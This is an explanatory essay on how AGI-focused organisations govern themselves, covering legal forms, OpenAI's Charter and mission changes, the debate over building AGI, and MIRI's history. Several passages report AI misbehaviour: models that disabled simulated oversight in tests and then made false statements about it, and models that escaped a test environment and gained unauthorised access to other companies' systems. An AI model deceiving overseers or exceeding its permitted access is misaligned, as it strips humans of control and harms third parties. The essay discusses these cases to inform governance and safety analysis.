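# How AI research organisations govern themselves to reduce existential risk from artificial general intelligence

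## Why organisations that study AGI need special governance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few organisations exist to make its arrival safe. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, under legal controls that few other companies have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, builds no such systems and campaigns for a halt to their development. The governance of these organisations is the set of rules that determine who picks their directors, where their money goes, what research they publish, who can stop them from releasing an AI model, and who can take them to court for abandoning their purpose.

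### AGI and what could go wrong with it

Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a measurable definition, AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, but the definition is still disputed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which would make an educated adult a poor standard of generality. The definition matters because some of the promises AI developers have made apply only once AGI is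 near.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future even if people survive.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback and cannot fully predict how they will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have told during training whether the agent's goal was to collect the coin or to reach that spot, because both goals led to the same behaviour.

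Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Published definitions differ mainly in how severe the loss must be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers cannot reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

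Experts differ widely on how likely that is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. According to the same survey, which used evidence from before December 2025, existing systems could not cause loss of control, although some models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it. The survey also reported that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly.

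### One organisation's decision, everyone's risk

According to the survey, loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and runs where it has enough access and permissions to do harm. A developer decides what to train, how to test it and where to run it. It makes these decisions internally, often before anyone outside knows the model exists, and the people who would be harmed have no say in them.

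Part of the problem is that the market gives a product's maker too little reason to prevent harm to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AI among such market failures. The usual remedy is to let the injured sue. That works badly where harms are diffuse or hard to trace to a design choice, and it could not work after an existential catastrophe, because there would be nobody to collect damages. Any safeguard against such a catastrophe has to be in place before the decision that would cause it.

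Competition discourages caution, because a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The sums are large. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and interpreted its prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, notes that OpenAI's employees are among its shareholders. Employees who own shares have a personal financial reason to favour a launch, whatever they believe about the risk.

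Suppose, though, that money played no part and every developer cared only for the common good. A problem would remain, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked it out with a small model. Several actors can each take some step that affects everyone. The step has a true value V, negative if it does harm, but each actor sees only V plus a random error of their own. An actor goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one actor wrongly goes ahead with a harmful step with probability

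p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N independent actors does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and each actor independently estimates that value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. A single actor will wrongly judge the step worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The risk rises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic actor can go ahead without the others' agreement.

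The model also suggests a partial remedy, which is for each actor to require a higher estimated value before acting, and to raise that threshold as the number of others who could act increases. In one version, where the true value is itself normally distributed around zero, the best threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four.

How far this applies to AI developers is debatable. They read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably not independent, which makes the effect weaker than the figures suggest. A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes the step has the same value whoever takes it, which AI developers commonly deny. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by John Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped to design Anthropic's structure, explains that the company's founders believe it can lead on safety only if it also leads in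 technology and sales. On that view, a careful developer in the lead does good merely by keeping a careless one out of that position.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that closely fits this reasoning. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, fear of a German bomb led him to confide in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether he was wrong to speak, but he did so because he believed that a worse actor was close behind.

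A forum post in reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, rejects the whole worry, arguing that acting without general consent is good more often than not. That may well be true of most new ventures, which others can undo if they go badly. The curse is more serious when a step could cause irreversible harm, as an existential catastrophe would be by definition. A group will also block too many good steps if any one member can block them. Anyone designing a power to stop an AI model therefore has to consider how many people hold it and whether each can use it alone.

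Laws might take the decision away from developers. But according to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed in 2023 that AI companies did not yet face the kinds of laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies, and this was one reason to build constraints into the company itself. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats an organisation's structure, incentives and culture as a foundation for managing AI risk, but warns that internal governance can become mere formal compliance, with committees that meet but change nothing. How well internal governance works therefore depends largely on who can enforce the rules, which varies with the organisation's legal form.

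### The legal forms

Directors of any US corporation owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The corporation's legal form determines whom or what they must be loyal to.

In an ordinary corporation, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders elect the board and approve fundamental changes such as mergers. According to Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting*, they normally vote in proportion to the shares they hold, so whoever owns most of the company controls it. They receive profit as dividends or through a higher share price. If directors breach their duties, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf against the people running it. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both legally based, sets no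 minimum shareholding for bringing such a suit, according to Open Casebook.

Delaware law gives each share one vote by default, but a company's certificate of incorporation can give a share more votes or fewer (statute text from FindLaw). Founders can therefore create several classes of shares and separate control of the company from claims on its profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, describes one class with a full claim on profits and no ordinary vote, and another, held by a trust, that has no claim on profits and elects most of the board.

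A US charity has no shareholders. It is usually a nonprofit corporation under state law that qualifies for federal tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service's *Exemption Requirements* sets out the conditions. The organisation must operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as charity, science or education, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. It may take no part in election campaigns, and lobbying for legislation may not be a substantial part of its work. The lobbying limit matters to any charity that campaigns for a law against building AGI. A charity can still pay salaries, and it can own a profit-making company. Investors in that company may take profits but, as Ebrahim explains, typically get no seat on the charity's board.

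Some of these federal conditions parallel state law (Congressional Research Service, 2015), and both the IRS and the state attorney general supervise a charity. The IRS can withdraw its tax exemption. The attorney general can go to court to keep charitable assets devoted to their purpose, which is the stronger power because it reaches the organisation's property and its directors. Donors and members of the public can rarely sue. Since sitting directors usually choose their own successors, a charity's board may face no outside check except an attorney general who has many other duties. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were both involved in OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

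OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). As in an ordinary company, a PBC's shareholders elect directors and receive profits. But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation.

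The duty to balance only weakly constrains directors. They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by an AI model might sue over the injury, but not over the board giving safety too little weight. Directors meet their balancing duty to shareholders if their decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test few decisions fail. The Delaware statute requires the company to report on its public benefit at least every two years, and only to shareholders. Ebrahim describes an annual report to shareholders and the public, which exceeds that requirement.

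Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue directors over how they weigh the public benefit. In a company worth $500 billion, roughly what investors thought OpenAI was worth in early 2026, that is $10 billion in shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Even then, only investors can sue, and they may have bought their shares for the profit. The PBC form thus protects directors who choose to put safety ahead of earnings, but almost nobody can use it to make them do so.

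A purpose trust deals with a different part of the problem, the choice of directors. In a typical trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. In a purpose trust, the trustees hold property, which may be shares with special voting rights, to advance a stated aim, and there are no beneficiaries to sue. Delaware's statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019), therefore lets the trust document appoint someone to enforce the purpose. If it doesn't, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint someone. An August 2025 amendment gave this person the title of "enforcer" and made the role a fiduciary one, according to *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) by the law firm Morris Nichols. Whoever writes the trust document thus largely decides who can later hold the trustees to its purpose. Morley and colleagues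 report that Anthropic's trust document gave this power to the company itself and to groups of its long-standing shareholders.

| Legal form | Who appoints those in charge | To whom or what they owe loyalty | Who can sue over the purpose | Who receives the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charity, 501(c)(3) | Usually the sitting directors | The charitable mission | The state attorney general, and few others | No private owner; any surplus stays with the mission |
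| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, by default one vote per share | The company and its shareholders | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf, for breach of duty | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless a special class of shares has the right | The company and its shareholders, with a duty to balance other interests | Holders of 2% of the shares; in a listed company, of $2 million worth if that is less | Shareholders |
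| Purpose trust | The trust document sets the method | The stated purpose | The enforcer whom the document or the court appoints | No beneficiary; trustees use the property for the purpose |

### Founding dates

- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later took the name MIRI.
- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London as an ordinary company. Google bought it in 2014.
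- **2015:** OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. It added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, Ebrahim recounts, to raise the money that its models required.
- **2021:** Seven former members of OpenAI's staff founded Anthropic. The earliest statement of its public benefit that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found among its corporate filings dates from the same year.

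## What each organisation is set up to do

A charity's directors owe loyalty to its stated mission, and a public benefit corporation's directors must weigh its stated public benefit. The wording of these statements therefore affects what directors may do and what an attorney general could accuse them of. OpenAI has written several different versions of its purpose since 2015.

### OpenAI's Charter

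OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under the Charter, OpenAI would try to build AGI as a means to that end, but it would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

OpenAI has not always kept to the distinction. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general defending the company's restructuring, quotes the Charter's wording but later describes the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, objects to this habit.

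The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test, unlike the psychological one that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. OpenAI does not specify whether "work" includes physical labour, or whether to measure its value at today's wages or at the wages that remain once AI has made some of it cheap. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI more loosely, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one of OpenAI's definitions years before the other.

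Under "broadly distributed benefits", one of its four principles, OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Humanity cannot sue, but Delaware's attorney general can act on its behalf, because state law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

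Under "long-term safety", OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research. Under "technical leadership", it argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". MIRI now takes the opposite view. The two principles also conflict, since OpenAI worries in the Charter about a race in the late stages of AGI development, and a developer that insists on staying at the cutting edge has to keep pace with whoever is racing. The last principle, "cooperative orientation", is about working with other institutions and sharing research, though OpenAI expected to publish less as security concerns grew.

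### The stop-and-assist clause

To address the danger of a race to build AGI, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building it before OpenAI did. The two sides would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If two leading developers join forces, neither has to cut testing short for fear of the other. A promise to join forces helps less when a third developer is close behind, because that developer could still pressure them to rush.

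Nobody outside the companies can tell when the clause would apply. The trigger is a forecast, and the Charter gives the two-year figure only as what a typical trigger "might" be. Making the forecast requires knowing how good the rival's unreleased models are, and judging whether the rival is ahead also requires knowing how good OpenAI's are. The Charter contains no test of whether a project is value-aligned or safety-conscious, and does not name anyone to judge. The rival would also have to agree to the help, and competition law might prevent two large firms from agreeing not to compete.

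Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, a careful rival may well have been within the two-year window too. But the clause applies only to a project that gets close *before* OpenAI does, so a management confident of its lead would never think the condition was met. The clause would bind OpenAI only when it was behind, which is also when its investors and employees would most want it to keep competing.

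The promise once had stronger backing. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract with investors, opens with a warning that the mission and the Charter's principles take precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The agreements of October 2025 that set the terms on which California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure are weaker. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new PBC must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out the mission. To bind the PBC legally, the clause would have to be in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state, but according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), it is not. The campaigners still thought the Charter's survival an important concession,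 and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it a key one. An attorney general could argue that ignoring the clause breaks the agreement, but California's text requires only that the PBC publish the Charter.

OpenAI has since adopted a second set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist promise is not among them. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This describes a shared pause, but it specifies no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. By June, OpenAI (2026) was presenting these five principles as the guide to its work. The Charter on its website still included the promise in September, but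 OpenAI had given little indication of how it regarded it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on the mission how it would carry out the promise.

### The word "safely"

Most US charities describe their mission each year in a tax return that the Internal Revenue Service makes public. Willison (2026) writes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the agency can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison collected and compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

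In the first of these returns, OpenAI's mission was to "help the world build safe AI technology", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2018, it dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans. In the return for 2021, its goal changed from helping others build safe AI to developing it itself. The word "safely" first appeared in the return for 2022, in which the mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity", and it stayed for 2023. In the return for 2024, OpenAI removed the words about safety and financial return and cut the statement to one sentence: its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

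That return became public in November 2025, just after the restructuring, and critics connected the two. Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, took the deletion as a signal that OpenAI now ranked profit above safety, and argued that its boards would be hard to hold to account for safety if the mission does not mention it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every earlier return had contained "safely", but only two of the texts printed in that article have the word. All the earlier returns did mention safe AI in some form, so the change removed safety from the mission entirely.

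Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words changed "to serve the same goal". The 2018 Charter gives this some support. The surviving sentence is the Charter's mission statement, so OpenAI brought its tax return into line with a text it had already used for years. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's aims changed in 2025, but it did remove a public commitment that anyone could quote against the company.

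The certificate of incorporation carries more legal weight than the tax return. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to intervene, reproduces two versions of the nonprofit's purpose. The 2015 version covers funding research, developing and distributing AI technology, and making it open source "when applicable", but mentions neither AGI nor safety. In 2020 OpenAI changed the purpose to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and added that the corporation "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology". The word "safely" therefore remains in the certificate, but only in a list of things the nonprofit is permitted to do.

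The restructuring agreements kept the mission as stated in the certificate and gave the PBC the same one. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, which is a firmer reading than the words "may also" easily support. An attorney general who sued OpenAI over safety would probably have to defend that reading in court.

California and Delaware also obtained a rule that partly makes up for the vague wording. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore cannot pursue profit for its own sake when deciding these issues, but they still have to decide what benefits humanity, and they may sincerely believe that an early release does. The chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025), argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company's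 commercial success and its mission advance together, partly because the nonprofit's shares will pay for charitable work. A director who agrees has a mission-based reason to value sales. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* had recommended that the PBC's certificate explain in detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone.

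### Four other mandates

Anthropic's purpose is shorter. Its 2021 certificate committed it to developing advanced AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison found that in later versions, up to 2024, the purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of ...". The text mentions neither AGI nor safety, so both have to be read into "responsibly". It also makes development part of the purpose. If Anthropic stopped building AI altogether, it would have trouble showing that it was still pursuing its stated benefit, whereas OpenAI could in principle fulfil its mission through another organisation's AGI. Anthropic could justify a delay more easily, since a responsible developer may need to wait.

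MIRI, which once hoped to solve alignment itself, now aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is a way to make it safe. It argues publicly and campaigns for an international halt, so it has no products to sell or models to release.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company announced that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Without customers, it has no launch dates to meet, and its researchers don't have to divide their time between safety and the next release. But the company gives up what it could learn from watching people use weaker systems, and it depends on investors who are willing to wait; they put in about $3 billion in its first year. Its first release would also be the most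 dangerous one it could make. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier, because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is developing a "Scientist AI" intended as a safer alternative to agents. Most developers are working on agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. The Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would look for explanations of what it observes and estimate how likely a given statement is to be true. It could also guard other companies' agents by estimating the probability that an action will cause harm before the agent takes it, and blocking the action if that probability is too high. However, someone could easily turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a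 goal and carrying out the answers. The design may remove the danger of an AI with bad goals of its own, but people with access to the system could still misuse it.

| Organisation | Stated aim | What it builds | Could it succeed if nobody built AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | General-purpose AI, aiming at AGI | No, though someone else could build it |
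| Anthropic | Responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | General-purpose AI | Yes, but it must develop advanced AI |
| MIRI | Prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe | Nothing | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | Build safe superintelligence | Superintelligence, originally with no earlier products | No |
| LawZero | Develop AI that is safe by design | AI that predicts and explains but does not act | Yes |

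### Should people who fear AGI build it?

The founders of all five organisations have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They disagree about what someone who believes this should do. The case for building runs in four steps:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one careful group decides.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take, and the one that gets there first will have a large influence on the outcome.
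3. Developers at the front can study the most capable systems directly, and governments listen to them when writing rules.
4. A careful developer can raise the money it needs to stay at the front and still remain careful.

In its 2025 letter to California, OpenAI argued that firms with no commitment to safe AI would overtake it unless it could raise capital comparable to that of Google and Meta. Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 two years earlier, which was more than donations could pay for.

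Altman cites GPT-2, an early language model, to show the value of studying real systems. OpenAI was nervous about releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the worry proved misplaced. The episode led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt to each. But GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, so its safe release is little evidence that a much more dangerous model could be released safely.

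Opponents argue that a new entrant gives existing developers another rival to beat, and that its methods and staff spread to them. AGI then arrives sooner, with less time for work on alignment. On this view, founders known for their fear of extinction do particular damage, because they can recruit researchers who would refuse to work for an ordinary technology company, and because their presence reassures officials that responsible people are in charge. Some critics conclude that safety-minded staff should resign. OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. Within nine years of its founding, its founders and former staff had started three more companies aiming at very advanced AI: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence Inc.

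A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Let r₀ be the chance of catastrophe if an ordinary developer reaches AGI first, and r₁ the chance if a careful one does. Let q be the chance that the careful developer's entry changes who gets there first, and a the extra risk that its entry adds by speeding up the race. Entering reduces the total risk only if

q(r₀ − r₁) > a.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% if an ordinary developer builds AGI first and 10% if a careful one does, and that a careful developer's entry has a 30% chance of changing the winner from ordinary to careful. Entry then lowers the risk by three percentage points, but it does net harm if it adds more risk than that by hastening AGI. Supporters of building think that care makes a large difference and that one more competitor adds little speed. MIRI holds that nobody, however careful, knows how to align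 a superintelligence. On that view, the two risks are nearly equal and the benefit of a careful developer winning is close to zero.

The builders' best reply is that, even if founding OpenAI in 2015 sped up the race, the large technology companies are now spending heavily whatever careful developers do. A careful developer that withdrew today would lose its influence, and its staff and customers would probably go to rivals. Someone could therefore regret that a developer entered the race and still defend its decision to stay.

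Opponents answer that "somebody will build it" is true only because each developer cites its rivals as a reason to continue, while being one of the rivals that the others cite. The claim would be false, they argue, if the few companies and governments able to train the largest models all agreed to stop. Rotblat's fear of a German bomb, which he later judged exaggerated, was a reason of the same kind. The builders can reply that nobody has yet shown how to reach or enforce such an agreement. OpenAI add that giving up AGI would be undesirable even if it were possible, because its potential benefits are so great.

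There is also disagreement over how many developers there should be. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future "where power is broadly distributed" is safer. Wide distribution guards against one company or government dominating the rest. But if a single holder of these systems could cause a catastrophe, having more holders makes it more likely that one will misjudge a risky step, as in the model by Bostrom and colleagues.

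There is some evidence on several of the disputed premises. Competition clearly speeds up product launches. Google announced its own chatbot a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is much harder to estimate how much sooner competition will bring AGI, since Google already had large language models.

Evidence is mixed on whether safety-minded developers are more careful. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Not For Private Gain, which describes OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious. A safety mandate did not prevent these failures at OpenAI or Anthropic. However, there are few cases, and a company that investigates and discloses its accidents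 will look worse than one that does neither.

The claim that a developer can remain among the leaders without giving up its safeguards looks weaker. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 because of competition for capital, and gave the same reason in 2025 for a restructuring that reduced the nonprofit's control. OpenAI wrote in its letter to California that recent investors had made their funding conditional on changes to its structure.

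How hard alignment will be is also an empirical question, but results from tests on today's models may not apply to much more capable ones, and the damage from a failed test on a superintelligence might be irreversible. Whether governments could agree on a halt is a political forecast. Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, but it could not settle how much risk of extinction is worth accepting to get AGI's benefits sooner, or whether a company may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

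## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: an organisation that does not build AGI

MIRI's founders meant to build a superhuman AI themselves, and MIRI then spent nearly two decades trying to work out how somebody could do so safely. It began campaigning for a halt to AGI development only after its leaders had lost confidence in this safety research.

### From building AI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, its goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so he thought the sooner such a mind existed, the better. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose stated in the institute's early tax returns: "Create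 a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

By about 2003 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that a superintelligence would share human morality. Intelligence makes a system better at achieving its goals but does not determine what those goals are, so someone would have to find a way to instil that morality. The institute turned most of its research to this problem more than a decade before people called it alignment.

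From 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly tried to recruit people, because hardly anyone else was working on the problem. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning and AI, which led to the online community LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and stopped holding large public events to concentrate on mathematics.

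Because nobody then knew what kind of program a superhuman AI would be, MIRI's researchers studied idealised agents, hoping to find principles that would hold for any design. They worked on decision theory (what a rational agent should choose, including when copies of it face the same choice) and on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

### Can an agent trust its successor?

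One problem MIRI studied concerns an AI that can build a better version of itself. It called this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author. An AI cannot predict every move of a more capable successor, because if it could, it would already be as capable. It therefore needs a reason to trust the successor that does not depend on knowing what the successor will do.

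MIRI's researchers made this precise with an agent that acts only on proof. The agent reasons in a formal mathematical theory T and has a goal G. It takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. Now it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It can't list the successor's future actions, but it knows that the successor will have proved each of them to lead to G. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "the successor has proved this" to "this is true". For every statement φ of the form "this action leads to G", it must therefore be able to prove

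□φ → φ,

where □φ means "T proves φ".

Anyone who trusts T will find that obvious. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that T can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ itself. The argument is short:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the assumption "not φ" to T.
2. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. This is the same as proving that the enlarged theory is consistent.
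3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency.
4. So T together with "not φ" is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

The agent can therefore approve its successor's actions only one at a time, using proofs it could have found itself, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable. The same obstacle arises with an exact copy of the agent and with its own future self. Since T can prove some weaker theories sound, the agent could approve a successor that used one of them, but each generation would then need a weaker theory than the last and could prove less.

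MIRI's best-known result partly gets around this problem. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method called logical induction, which replaces proof with probability. It gives every mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising it so that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from its mistakes while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner that uses this method comes to trust its own later estimates without claiming certainty about them, so Löb's theorem does not rule out that trust. The method requires far too much computation for practical use.

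These results did not show how to train a safe neural network. The agent in the argument has an explicit goal, theory and decision rule, so a mathematician can prove things about it. A neural network has billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, compared such systems to black boxes in a statement to a US Senate forum. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give an AI a particular goal. So even a complete theory of trustworthy successors would not help an engineer who could not build the required property into a network or check for it.

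MIRI had described the mathematics as a way to become less confused about agents, rather than as a design for one. That is a fair reason to do the work, but it makes progress hard to measure. Outsiders doubted the research from early on. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend donations to the organisation. He argued, among other things, that developers could build AI as a tool that answers questions instead of an agent that acts. Yudkowsky replied that a tool powerful enough to plan for people would raise most of the same problems.

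Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky went on to lead, had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it gave the institute $500,000 in 2016. It nevertheless gave $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, according to Timelines Wiki.

### The turn to policy

In 2017 MIRI's leaders concluded from AI's progress and the money flowing into it that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They added a new programme that relied more on engineering, and in 2018 they stopped publishing most of their results by default. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had no replacement ready, and spent the next two years looking for other plans and publishing debates with other alignment researchers.

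GPT-4, released in March 2023, was more capable than some at MIRI had expected, which left less time for a technical solution. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Also in March, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum later that year, the majority leader opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

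In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to succeed. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* names policymakers as the main audience and also makes a more modest request, that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch" so that they can shut development down if they later decide to.

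The announcement included a dissent from a MIRI staff member, who thought that MIRI's advantage still lay in research and that scientific arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than appeals to the public. Some readers objected that MIRI would win little political influence while discouraging people from technical work. Bourgon's argument holds only if alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding in time, and most researchers in the field are more hopeful than that. However, MIRI was giving up on its research after two decades, which did its reputation some harm, so its leaders had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

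MIRI does not want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use the delay to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

### The draft agreement

MIRI set up a technical governance team in 2024 to work out how a halt could operate. In November 2025 the team published a draft international agreement (Scher et al., 2025), which the United States and China would lead and other countries would join later. The team estimates that a halt by the US alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

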